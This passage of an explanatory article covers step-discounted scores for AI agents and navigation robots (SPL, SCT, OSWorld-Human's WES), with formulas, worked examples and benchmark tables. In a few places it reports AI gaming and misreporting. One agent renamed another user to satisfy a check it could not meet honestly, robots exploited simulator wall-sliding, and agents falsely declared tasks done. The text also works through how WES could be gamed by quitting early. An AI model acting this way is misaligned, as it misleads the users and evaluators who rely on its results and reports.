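# Scoring AI agents by task completion and number of steps

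## How a step-discounted score is built

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on an environment, such as a desktop, a website, a game, or a company's records. At each step, the model receives a screenshot or description of the current situation and picks an action, such as a click or a command. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each result. The simplest rule gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. A step-discounted score starts from that rule and subtracts part of the 1 if the agent took more steps than a reference solution.

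### Runs, harnesses and final states

A step is one interaction between the agent and its environment, such as a click, a tool call (a request to another program) or a move in a game. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. Many benchmarks set a step budget, which is the maximum number of steps in a run. If the agent hasn't finished the task by then, the run ends and the task counts as failed.

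The model relies on a harness, the software that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The choice of harness can change the results considerably. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o in two harnesses on the office tasks of a simulated software company. The model completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in the other.

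Outcome-based scoring evaluates the final state of a run and ignores the steps the agent took. If the task was to book a flight, the check is whether the database contains a reservation, regardless of whether the agent reported a successful booking. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks of this type. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, tests the final state of the container (the isolated system in which the agent works), not the commands used to reach it. WorkBench compares five databases with the correct result and also counts changes that nobody asked for.

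The advantage is that a task with many good routes needs only one check, and different laboratories can reproduce the comparison. But an agent can satisfy a check without doing the work. One agent that Xu and colleagues tested was supposed to question a coworker but could not find them on the company chat, so it changed another user's name to that coworker's. A check can also reject good work. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

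Most checks read the state when the run stops, but a delayed operation may still change it afterward. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed agent actions and found that the verdict at stopping time differed from the eventual verdict for every operation with a delay. A step discount multiplies whatever the check returns, so any error in the check carries over into the discounted score.

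### Credit for part of a task

On long tasks, a verdict of 0 or 1 is also coarse. An agent that does nothing and an agent that misses one last field both get 0. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in their benchmark, TheAgentCompany, by dividing each of its 175 tasks into checkpoints, intermediate milestones worth a set number of points. They then computed two scores. The full completion score is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is

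partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × full score

An agent with 4 of 5 points therefore gets 0.4, and the fifth point raises its score to 1. That last point is worth more than the other four together because the formula is designed to reward partial progress but to reward finishing much more. The best model Xu and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 30.3% on full completion and 39.3% on partial completion. Under the formula, those scores imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on an average task.

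Those results are out of date, but benchmarks still pair a strict score with a lenient one. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports both for 108 desktop tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints each. In June 2026 the best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Newer models have since overtaken it. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% and 77.9%, although Anthropic ran that test with modified tasks and grading.

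The ranking can depend on which of the two scores is used. In the June results, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% to 48.9%) but well behind it on full completion (13.0% to 18.2%). Epoch AI, a research institute, charts full completion. Steel.dev ranks by partial credit because it considers that score better at separating the systems.

### Why anyone discounts for steps

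A step discount separates better successes from worse ones, as partial credit does for failures. One reason people want it is to account for time. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang found in *OSWorld-Human* (2025) that agents can spend tens of minutes on desktop tasks that take a person a few. OpenAI now reports minutes beside the score, with GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% in roughly 75. Steps also cost money, since each one usually involves a paid call to a model, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on the same benchmark. Each extra step adds risk too, because the interface may change before the agent acts and any action could do damage. Finally, people want to distinguish insight from brute force. An agent that tries every menu in turn will often reach the right setting eventually, and the final state then looks the same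 as if it had known where to go.

Agents with similar success can take very different numbers of steps. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 with a median of 160 steps per run, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 with a median of 33. Extra steps use resources, but they are poor evidence that the agent was lost, because within each model the correlation between a run's step count and its score was weak, between -0.15 and +0.17.

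### The formula

Most step-discounted scores are variants of one formula:

score = S × (r / max(a, r))^k

S is 1 if the run passes the final-state check and 0 otherwise. The benchmark compares the number of steps the agent took, a, to a reference step count, r. The ratio r/a is the agent's step efficiency, and the exponent k sets how steep the discount is. A benchmark's overall score is usually the average over its tasks.

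For a task with a reference of 8 steps, the formula gives these values:

| Result | Steps taken (a) | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Success | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Success | 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Success | 16 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Success | 24 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Failure | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The "max" caps the score at 1. Without it, the agent that finished in 6 steps would score 8/6, or 1.33, and a few such runs could make up for outright failures on other tasks. The cap matters only when the reference is a count that an agent could beat, such as one taken from people, rather than a true shortest path. Its drawback is that if the best possible solution takes 4 steps and the reference is 8, an agent that takes 8 steps, twice as many as needed, still gets full marks.

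Multiplying by S keeps an agent from improving its score by giving up. On step count alone, the failure after 3 steps would be the best run in the table. This matters in practice. In TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o averaged 14.6 steps per task against 27.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but completed less than a third as many tasks. Xu and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o was better at giving up early on tasks beyond its reach. A failure scores zero whether it takes 3 steps or 300, so the formula does not penalize an agent for failing slowly.

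Because the discount is a ratio, the first extra steps lower the score the most. With k = 1 and a reference of 8 steps, the ninth step lowers the score by 0.11 and the seventeenth by only 0.03. The same number of extra steps also lowers the score less on a longer task. Four extra steps bring the score down to 0.67 when the reference is 8, and to 0.95 when it is 80.

### Four choices behind the number

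An evaluator must decide four things before computing the score: what counts as a step, where the reference step count comes from, how steep the discount is, and how failures and retries affect the result.

The definition of a step can change a score severalfold. Xu and colleagues counted each call to the language model as one step. In OSWorld 2.0, a single step can include several tool calls if the harness allows the model to batch them. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 481.8 tool calls per task in 103 steps with batching, and 190.5 tool calls in 190.5 steps without it. If the reference for a task were 100 steps and k were 1, a successful run of the batched length would score 0.97 if model calls count as steps and 0.21 if tool calls do. The unbatched run would score 0.52 either way. Batching can therefore raise or lower the score depending on a definition that readers of a leaderboard may never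 see.

Step count also tracks cost only loosely. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 used 95 steps per task and Claude Opus 4.8 with batching used 103, but the Claude runs cost almost three times as much.

When the environment is a map or a network of links, a computer can find the shortest route to use as the reference. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (2026) measures efficiency as the number of steps a player takes above the optimal route from one Wikipedia article to another. Desktop work rarely allows such a calculation, so researchers write out a minimal solution by hand or count the steps that people take. The agent's score then depends on human judgement or habits.

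Some benchmarks don't use a reference step count. *Odysseys* (2026) consists of long web tasks with no known optimal step count, and it divides the score on each task by the number of steps, then averages the results over all tasks. A perfect result scores 0.1 in 10 steps and 0.01 in 100 steps, even if neither task can be solved faster, so short tasks dominate the average. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of small video games, divides the average number of steps in won games by the maximum number of steps taken and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that wins in 50 steps where the maximum is 200 gets 0.75. This score compares the agent with the slowest play but doesn't show how far it is from the best.

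The exponent k sets how heavily extra steps reduce the score. With k = 0 there is no discount, and the score is the plain success rate. Robot navigation's "success weighted by path length" uses k = 1, and the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses k = 2. No measurement can show which value is right, because the choice depends on how much completion one would give up for speed. For example, an agent that finishes half its tasks at exactly the reference pace and fails the rest averages 0.5. An agent that finishes every task also averages 0.5 if it takes twice the reference number of steps with k = 1, or only 1.41 times that number with k = 2. The discount therefore does more than break ties between equally successful agents, since it can rank a thorough but somewhat slow agent below one that fails half its tasks.

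The formula describes a single run, so it doesn't specify how to count retries, whether within a run or of the whole task. In the Wikipedia game, the language models were allowed up to five retries when they hallucinated (made something up), and these extra queries did not count as steps. Human players needed fewer steps than GPT-4o at a comparable success rate, and *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* notes that counting queries would make the models look even less efficient. If an agent fails a whole task with a reference of 8 steps, then starts again and succeeds in 8, it scores 1 if only the successful attempt counts, 0 if only the first attempt counts, and something in between if a includes the steps of the failed attempt.

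## Robot navigation: success weighted by path length

Success weighted by path length (SPL) was the first widely adopted score of this kind. It came from research on robots that find their way through buildings, and it discounts for the distance a robot travels instead of its number of actions. Navigation research grew quickly in the two years before 2018, but teams defined tasks and measured results in incompatible ways. A working group from several universities, Intel, Facebook and the Allen Institute for AI met to agree on common methods. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presents the group's recommendations, with SPL as the primary measure.

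Most of these robots are simulated and move through 3D models of buildings. Depending on the task, the robot receives the coordinates of its goal, written directions, or only the name of an object to find, such as a refrigerator.

### The DONE rule

The group first had to define success. Some earlier benchmarks ended a run and counted it as a success as soon as the robot came close enough to the goal. The group recommended against this because a robot could then "merely stumble upon the goal" and pass without recognizing that it had arrived. Instead, the robot must take a special action, which the group called DONE, to declare that it has finished. The benchmark checks the robot's position at that moment, and a robot that never takes the action fails, however close it came.

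By default, the robot has to stop within twice its body width of the goal. This distance is measured along a walkable route, because a robot on the wrong side of a wall can be very close to the goal in a straight line and still have far to go.

The rule still makes a large difference. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model and tested it on finding kinds of objects that had not been goals in its training. It came within 0.25 m of the goal in 76% of runs but succeeded in only 52%. A version given the correct names of the objects in view and the distance to the goal succeeded in 89%. In one run, an earlier system called LightNav-0 came within 0.25 m of a flower vase at step 40, which would have counted as a quick success if the benchmark ended runs automatically. It then turned away and stopped 7.4 m from the vase at step 280.

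Success also depends on the labels in the building model. Liu and colleagues found that one standard benchmark failed robots for stopping at a couch that its annotators had labeled "sofa". The exploration program that generated their training examples succeeded in 72% of runs under the official check and 96% under a corrected one, which also left out runs with faulty labels.

### The formula and its three examples

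For N runs, the formula is

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. This is the general formula of the previous section with k = 1 and distances in place of step counts. The benchmark's software computes ℓᵢ from a map of the building, which the robot need not have. A robot can stop slightly short of the goal and still succeed, which can make pᵢ less than ℓᵢ, so the formula uses the "max" to keep the score from exceeding 1.

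Anderson and colleagues gave three examples:

- A robot that succeeds in half its runs, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5.
- A robot that succeeds in every run but travels twice as far as necessary also has an SPL of 0.5.
- A robot that succeeds in half its runs and travels twice as far as necessary in those has an SPL of 0.25.

Reporting the success rate alongside SPL distinguishes the first two robots. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which is 1 for the first robot and 0.5 for the other two. The group also encouraged researchers to report other measures, such as the final distance to the goal, the number of collisions and the energy used.

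### Exploring during the run and before it

The path length pᵢ covers everything from the start of the run to DONE, so detours lower a robot's score. This mattered in Room-to-Room (R2R), a benchmark in which robots follow written directions. Several teams used beam search, in which the agent collects many candidate routes, ranks them and picks the best. The contest rules did not let a team submit only the chosen route. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (2019) describes how one team complied by submitting a log in which the robot walked every candidate route, backtracked between them and ended with the chosen one. This did not change the success rate, which depends only on the final position, but SPL falls to 0.01 or 0.02 for agents of this type, according to *Learning to Navigate Unseen Environments* (2019).

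*Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) reproduces the top of the R2R leaderboard from July 2023, which includes these results:

| Entry | Exploration | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | None beforehand | 86% | 0.76 |
| EarlyToBed | Single run | 80% | 0.70 |
| LILY | Beam search, within the run | 78% | 0.01 |
| TAIICX | In the test buildings, before the run | 73% | 0.69 |

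LILY and TAIICX both gained information by exploring, but only LILY's exploration counted toward its path length. The score therefore depends heavily on when a run begins. Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to measure and report any time a robot spent in the test building before the run, but the formula doesn't include it.

### Whether 0.5 is a good score

The working group called SPL "a rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex buildings that a robot had not seen before. It said researchers could set a more reliable standard for each dataset by measuring how well people perform.

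*Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues, 2022) did this for object search. Online workers steered a simulated robot through scanned buildings, looking for things such as a chair or a plant. They succeeded in 93.7% of runs but had an SPL of 0.425, below the group's "good" level. The winner of a 2021 robot contest on the same task succeeded in 34.6% of runs and had an SPL of 0.079.

People scored low because they had to look around, peeking into rooms and circling tables. Their recorded searches averaged 243 actions, compared with 67 for the shortest paths. The R2R results are much higher, at 0.76, because written directions reduce the need to search. An SPL of 0.5 is therefore mediocre for following directions, but better than people do when finding a chair in an unfamiliar house.

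For this reason, Liu and colleagues left SPL out of their main results. They argue that the shortest path assumes the robot already knows where the object is, which is never true in a search. In an appendix, they replaced the shortest path with the route of a program that systematically explores the building until it finds the object. Their model, when given correct object names and distances, succeeded in 91.6% of runs. Its SPL was 0.49 against the shortest path and 0.68 against the program's route. Using the program's route is fairer to a robot that has to search, but it makes the score depend on how well that program explores. Because of the "max" in the formula, a robot that takes a shorter route than the program gets no extra credit.

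### Faults found in use

Two years after the original recommendations, a second working group looked at object search in more detail. Its paper, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), listed several problems with SPL that specialists understood but other researchers might not know about.

One limitation is that the metric scores success as either 0 or 1, so a robot that travels 30 m and stops just outside the success radius scores no better than one that never moves.

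This sharp boundary also makes the average noisy. Suppose a robot always follows a path with an efficiency of 0.9, but small motor errors put half its stops just inside the radius and half just outside. The runs are almost identical, yet each scores either 0.9 or 0. Over 100 runs, the average has a standard error of 0.045, so two equally good robots could easily end up 0.06 apart by chance. Batra and colleagues also saw high variance in their experiments, especially with noisy movement, and concluded that researchers need a very large set of runs to trust the result. The plain success rate has the same problem, because the noise comes from counting each run as either a success or a failure.

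SPL counts only distance, so a robot that turns 30 degrees at a time can spend 12 actions looking around in a full circle before every move without lowering its score. Batra and colleagues also saw an advantage in this. Distance does not depend on how a robot divides its movement into actions, so researchers can use SPL to compare robots with different controls.

Like any such ratio, SPL penalizes the same detour more on a short path than on a long one. A robot that travels 4 m when the shortest path is 2 m scores 2/4, or 0.50. With the same two extra metres on a 20 m path, it scores 20/22, or 0.91. In the 2020 contest that Batra and colleagues describe, the shortest paths ranged from 1 m to 30 m, so two extra metres could lower a robot's score by as much as 0.67 or as little as 0.06.

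The difference disappears if a robot wastes a fixed share of every path. But some waste, such as a wrong turn at the start, does not grow with distance, so a robot can score higher on one dataset than on another because the paths are longer. Batra and colleagues warned against comparing SPL across datasets, or across parts of one dataset with very different path lengths. They did not propose a replacement and kept SPL as the measure for object search.

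Some robots also learned to exploit the way simulators recorded their paths. In many simulators, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in video games. Trained robots used this to take shortcuts, and the straight lines between their recorded positions passed through places where no robot could go. A real robot has to stop when it hits something, so these strategies failed badly outside the simulator. The organizers of the 2020 contest turned sliding off.

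### Time instead of distance

The shortest path is not always the fastest. A robot that hugs every corner may have to stop and turn repeatedly, while one that drives in a wide curve goes farther but arrives sooner. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, proposed a measure that replaces distance with time:

SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest time in which a robot that moves the same way could have reached the goal. A planning program estimates T by sampling many positions in the building and connecting them into the fastest route it can find, given the robot's top speeds and starting direction.

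They then compared a robot that has to stop before turning with robots that can drive in curves, all with the same top speeds. They used only the simulated runs in which every version succeeded, so that differences in success rate would not affect the comparison. The stopping robot had a higher SPL than the curving robots (0.95 compared with 0.90 to 0.92) but a lower SCT (about 0.72 compared with 0.88 to 0.94).

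A test with a real robot in an apartment gave similar results. Over two routes with three trials each, the curving robot averaged 48 seconds and the halting one 74, although the curving robot traveled slightly farther (7.0 m compared with 6.8 m). The curving robot scored higher on SCT (0.57 to 0.37), while the halting one scored higher on SPL (0.91 to 0.89). The SPL gap is smaller than the variation between trials, so the simulation is better evidence that SPL can rank the slower robot first.

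The choice of measure also matters in training. Yokoyama and colleagues at first rewarded robots for every movement that brought them closer to the goal. When they phased out this reward, leaving a bonus for success and a small penalty per step, one curving robot's SCT rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and its success rate from 93% to 99%, while the halting robot's scores barely changed.

SCT counts the time a robot spends turning, which SPL ignores. Like SPL, it has a sharp boundary between success and failure, and because it is a ratio, ten wasted seconds lower the score more on a short trip than on a long one. SCT also requires a separate estimate of the fastest time for each way of moving, whereas SPL can use the same shortest path for every robot that fits through the same spaces.

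### Current use

SPL is still standard. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a key metric" for robots that follow directions, and lists it among nine measures. Another of the nine, the oracle success rate, counts a run as successful if the robot was close enough to the goal at any time, so the difference between it and the ordinary success rate shows how often robots get close enough but fail to stop there. Other measures on the list compare the shape of the robot's path with a reference route, or apply the SPL discount only if the robot also identifies the right object. New benchmarks use SPL too. It is the primary measure in *OdorSpaces* (2026), in which robots locate the source of a smell.

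Wang and colleagues used different measures for their own tests with a real robot. They ran two systems 100 times each across ten places, including a library, a café and a garden. The better system came close enough to its goal in 67% of runs, stopped there in 51%, and also stopped where the directions meant in only 37%. They also counted collisions, which ended a run. The better system collided in 7% of runs and the other in 51%. The weaker system tended to begin by turning a full circle, which would not have affected its SPL.

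Researchers now apply SPL to general-purpose language models as well. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mine Odyssey*, tested eight of them on 180 tasks in Minecraft copies of real places, such as Buckingham Palace and Midtown Manhattan. The agent has to visit up to 12 named stops in order and then declare that it has finished, as under the DONE rule. A search algorithm computes the shortest route through all the stops. These are the results for three of the models, with distances and decisions averaged over all tasks, including failures:

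| Model | Success | SPL | Distance (blocks) | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 0.54 | 1,033 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 0.50 | 1,052 | 251 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 0.17 | 620 | 410 |

Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of 0.68 for Claude Opus 5.5's successful runs and 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra's. Opus 5.5 took somewhat more direct routes when it succeeded, although the tasks it solved may have been easier. But Opus 5.5 made more than twice as many decisions per task to cover about the same distance, so discounting success by the number of decisions instead of path length would have widened Astra's lead. Gemini 3.8 Flash made over half its decisions within one block of the same spot, often inspecting the map, opening menus and processing screenshots. These actions, like turning in place, add nothing to the path length.

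### From buildings to software

Much of SPL works equally well for an agent that uses a computer. A benchmark can require the agent to declare that it has finished, and can then check the final state, score failures as 0, and count every action the agent took. The benchmark needs only a way to check the final state and a complete log of the agent's actions.

The shortest path is usually unavailable in other settings. Computing it requires knowing every place the agent could be, every move it could make from there, and the length of each move. A map of a building provides this information. Even in Minecraft, Cao and colleagues had to approximate the shortest path, using a grid of half-block squares and excluding swimming and jumping across gaps. They also recorded the agent's position only about once per second, so the measured path may be shorter than the one it took.

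An office task, such as preparing an expense report from a folder of receipts, usually has no such map. The files and programs can be in far too many states to list, several reports may be acceptable, and a short script may replace dozens of clicks. A researcher can write down a good solution but can rarely prove that no shorter one exists.

Software also has no fixed unit like the metre, because the definition of a step varies. An agent in an unfamiliar program often has to search for a setting, as a robot has to search for a refrigerator. If its solution is compared with that of someone who already knows where every setting is, even a sensible search will score poorly, as people's searches did in the object-search tests.

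Designers of software benchmarks have therefore based the reference on human data. The puzzle-game benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), whose scoring formula is "inspired by" SPL, uses the number of actions that human players needed. OSWorld-Human uses step counts that people annotated for desktop tasks.

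## OSWorld-Human: desktop tasks scored against human step counts

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 tasks drawn from real uses of browsers, office programs and other common software. In one task, for example, the agent must duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. The agent works on the desktop of a virtual machine (a computer simulated by software), and a script checks the machine's final state. OSWorld-Human adds a reference step count for every task, so an agent that takes unnecessary steps scores lower.

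Abhyankar and colleagues built OSWorld-Human because agents were slow. In the first version of their study, from 2025, they timed Agent S2, a leading open-source agent, on 37 of the tasks. The agent needed 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a remote-login account restricted to one folder. It called a language model to plan each step and then review the result, and these calls took 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Every step requires such calls, so the step count is a reasonable stand-in for time, although it understates how much time a long run takes. The agent sends the model the history of all its earlier steps, so a late step can take three times as long as an early one.

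### Writing the human solutions

Most OSWorld tasks come with a source, such as a forum thread explaining how to change a browser setting. The annotators, two computer science graduate students, translated those instructions into the actions that OSWorld allows. Where the source was missing or ambiguous, they worked out the steps themselves and compared the outcome with the benchmark's correct result. They went through the dataset twice and checked each other's solutions until they agreed. They then carried out every solution by hand in the virtual machine and confirmed that it passed the official check.

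Replaying the solutions showed that each one works, but not that it is the shortest. The annotators ruled out some shorter solutions. They avoided scripts unless the source used one, because a typical user would not write a script to edit a spreadsheet. This rule did not apply to tasks about the operating system. They allowed keyboard shortcuts.

The human solutions also involve no searching, so an agent that has to look for a setting loses credit, just as a robot loses credit under SPL when it has to search for its goal.

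### Single and grouped actions

Each task has two reference counts. The single-action count counts every action as a step. The grouped count treats actions that a person could carry out from one view of the screen as one step. Clicking on a text field, typing a phrase and pressing Enter are three single actions but one group, because nothing that appears in between affects what to do next. If an action opens a new window, a new group begins, since the agent has to see the window before it can click in it.

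The difference between the counts depends on the software. These are the average lengths of the human solutions in four applications:

| Application | Single actions | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird (email) | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| Chrome (web browser) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.6 | 5.9 |

Grouping helps most with spreadsheets, where the cells usually stay in view. The grouped count estimates how few model calls a task would need if the agent planned several actions at once.

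The grouped count is a harsh standard for an agent whose harness allows only one action per step. If a spreadsheet task takes a human 14 single actions in 6 groups, an agent that copies the human solution exactly, one action at a time, has an efficiency of 14/14, or 1, against the single-action count and 6/14, or 0.43, against the grouped count. The harness causes this gap, so the agent can't close it by choosing different actions.

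*MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated user's personal computer, counts single actions, even when a model issues several in one turn.

### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues call their measure the Weighted Efficiency Score, or WES. Its first part, WES+, covers the successful runs. For n tasks, it is

WES+ = (1/n) × Σ Sᵢ × rᵢ / aᵢ

This is the general formula with k = 1 (S for success, r for reference steps, a for steps taken), averaged over the tasks but without the "max" that caps each run's efficiency at 1. Abhyankar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can beat the human count by using abilities that don't involve the screen. If an agent replaces a 14-step spreadsheet solution with a 2-step script, its efficiency on that task is 7, which adds as much to the total as seven tasks completed in exactly the human number of steps.

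The full score also penalizes slow failures:

WES = WES+ × (1 − f / B)

Here f is the average number of steps in the agent's failed runs, and B is its step budget. An agent whose failed runs average 10 steps out of a budget of 50 keeps 80% of its WES+, and one whose failed runs average 40 steps keeps 20%. The general formula has no equivalent of this factor, the failure multiplier.

The 2025 version of the study reported the two parts separately, as WES+ and a penalty called WES−. WES− penalized each failed run by the share of the budget it used, then averaged those penalties over all tasks, including the successful ones. The final version, from 2026, replaced WES− with the multiplier, which causes most of the problems described below.

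### Results for 16 agents

Abhyankar and colleagues applied WES to 16 agents with published runs on the OSWorld leaderboard. The best agent, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks, but its WES was 15.6% with single-action counts and 9.6% with grouped counts.

The 2025 figures make it possible to see where the rest went. Dividing WES+ by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs. Dividing the old penalty by the failure rate gives the share of the budget that an average failed run used, and subtracting that from 1 gives the multiplier. The last three columns of this table come from those calculations, with single-action counts:

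| Agent (step budget) | Success | WES+ | Efficiency of successes | Failure multiplier | Estimated WES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 (100) | 42.5% | 23.7% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 14.6% |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 (50) | 41.4% | 28.2% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 15.7% |
| InfantAgent (50) | 35.3% | 13.3% | 0.38 | 0.66 | 8.8% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 (50) | 34.5% | 20.0% | 0.58 | 0.36 | 7.2% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO (50) | 24.6% | 15.6% | 0.63 | 0.79 | 12.3% |
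| GPT-4 (15) | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 5.8% |

The estimate is almost identical to the published 15.6% for the best agent but a little off for some others, partly because the final version uses slightly different success rates.

Abhyankar and colleagues found that WES largely preserved the order of the agents, but there are clear exceptions. In the final results, UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed 23.7% of the tasks and scored 11.0%, while InfantAgent completed 35.0% and scored 8.4%. InfantAgent scored lower mainly because it took far more steps in its successful runs, and it was already behind on WES+ before the failure multiplier was applied.

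The multiplier also changes the order. Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 is third of these six agents on WES+, but its failed runs used an average of 64% of the budget, which drops it to fifth. It completed about 10 more tasks in every 100 than UI-TARS-72B-DPO, with similar efficiency, but still finished well behind it. Someone who sits and waits for the agent might agree with that ranking, but someone who leaves it running overnight would probably prefer the extra completed tasks.

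### How failed runs use their steps

A penalty for long failures makes sense if the extra steps are wasted, and many of them are. For the final version of their paper, Abhyankar and colleagues checked the failed runs of GTA1, an agent framework from Salesforce and two universities, for loops, in which an agent keeps repeating itself without making progress. Loops accounted for 66% of the steps in runs that failed after more than 50 steps.

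Other agents show a similar pattern. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* that failed runs were 2.8 times as long as successful ones for the small model EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times as long for Qwen3-VL-8B. The failed runs also contained many more repeated actions.

In a sizable share of the failed runs that Wei and colleagues examined, the model declared the task done instead of looping. Each action had looked sensible, but the model had drifted away from what the user wanted. The failure multiplier penalizes these failures only lightly. With a budget of 50 steps, an agent whose failures all end after 10 steps with a false report of success has a multiplier of 0.8, while an agent whose failures all run to the cutoff has a multiplier of 0. Yet the false report may well do the user more harm, because a run that hits the cutoff is an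 obvious failure.

### Faults in the failure multiplier

The most serious fault is that the multiplier depends on the average length of the failures, regardless of how many there are. An agent that completes 368 of the 369 tasks at exactly the human pace, but fails the last one after using its whole budget, would have a WES+ of 0.997. Its average failure length would be 100% of the budget, so the multiplier and the WES would both be 0.

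That agent could raise its score by failing a second task. If it gave up on another task after one step, its two failures would average 25.5 steps out of 50, and the multiplier would rise to 0.49. WES+ would fall only to 0.995, so the WES would rise from 0 to 0.49. The old penalty didn't have this flaw because it averaged over all the tasks. One failure that used the whole budget would have lowered the agent's score by 1/369, or about 0.003.

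An agent can also earn a respectable score by reporting that every task is impossible. About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, according to Epoch AI, and an agent passes these by reporting that they can't be done. If an agent gives that answer to every task in its first step, and the human solution to an impossible task also counts as one step, the agent's WES with a budget of 50 steps is 0.08 × (1 − 1/50), or 7.8%. InfantAgent scored 8.4% by completing 35.0% of the tasks.

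The multiplier also depends on the size of the budget. A failed run of 20 steps gets a multiplier of 0.6 if the budget is 50 steps and 0.8 if it is 100. Abhyankar and colleagues used each agent's own budget and considered this the fairest policy, because an agent with a larger budget may take more steps. That reasoning holds for runs that use the whole budget, but if an agent stops on its own, a larger budget only makes the penalty milder.

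Developers often have a good reason to raise the step budget anyway. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing 42.9% of the tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Other agents gain nothing from the extra steps. On the longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed about 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Under WES, an agent like this could still score higher with a larger budget, provided most of its failed runs ended well before the cutoff.

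When the final-state check wrongly rejects a successful run, the agent loses its efficiency credit for the task, and its steps are also added to the average for failures. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models and people review runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Of 57 such runs from OSWorld, 10 (17.5%) should not have counted against the agent. In 8, the agent had found a valid solution that the check did not recognize, and in 2 the task was broken (one asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information). With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often the check accepts incorrect work.

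### How many extra steps agents take

The final version of OSWorld-Human concludes that the runs of leading agents are 2.7 to 4.3 times longer than necessary. These figures are the best agent's success rate divided by its two WES scores (41.4/15.6 and 41.4/9.6). They are not ratios of steps, because WES includes the failure multiplier. If the agent had given up sooner on the tasks it failed, the figures would have been lower without any change to its successful runs.

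The 2025 version put the range at 1.4 to 2.7. It used WES+, which leaves out the length of failures. For the same agent, that calculation gives 1.5 with single actions and 2.4 with grouped actions. The range is higher in the final version because the formula changed, not because the agent became slower.

Even the 1.5 understates the average overhead, because it is the inverse of the average efficiency, which gives little weight to very long runs. If one successful run takes as many steps as the human and another takes four times as many, their efficiencies are 1 and 0.25. These average 0.625, and the inverse is 1.6, while the average of the two step ratios is 2.5.

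Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues (2025), in *UI-CUBE*, compared step counts directly. They work at UiPath, an automation company, and tested five agents, three of which were versions of the company's own. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as filing an expense report in a mock-up of business software. People averaged 5.6 steps on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones. The table gives each agent's steps as a multiple of the human count, along with its success rates at the same screen resolution:

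| Agent | Steps, simple | Steps, complex | Steps, overall | Success, simple | Success, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 82.4% | 13.4% |
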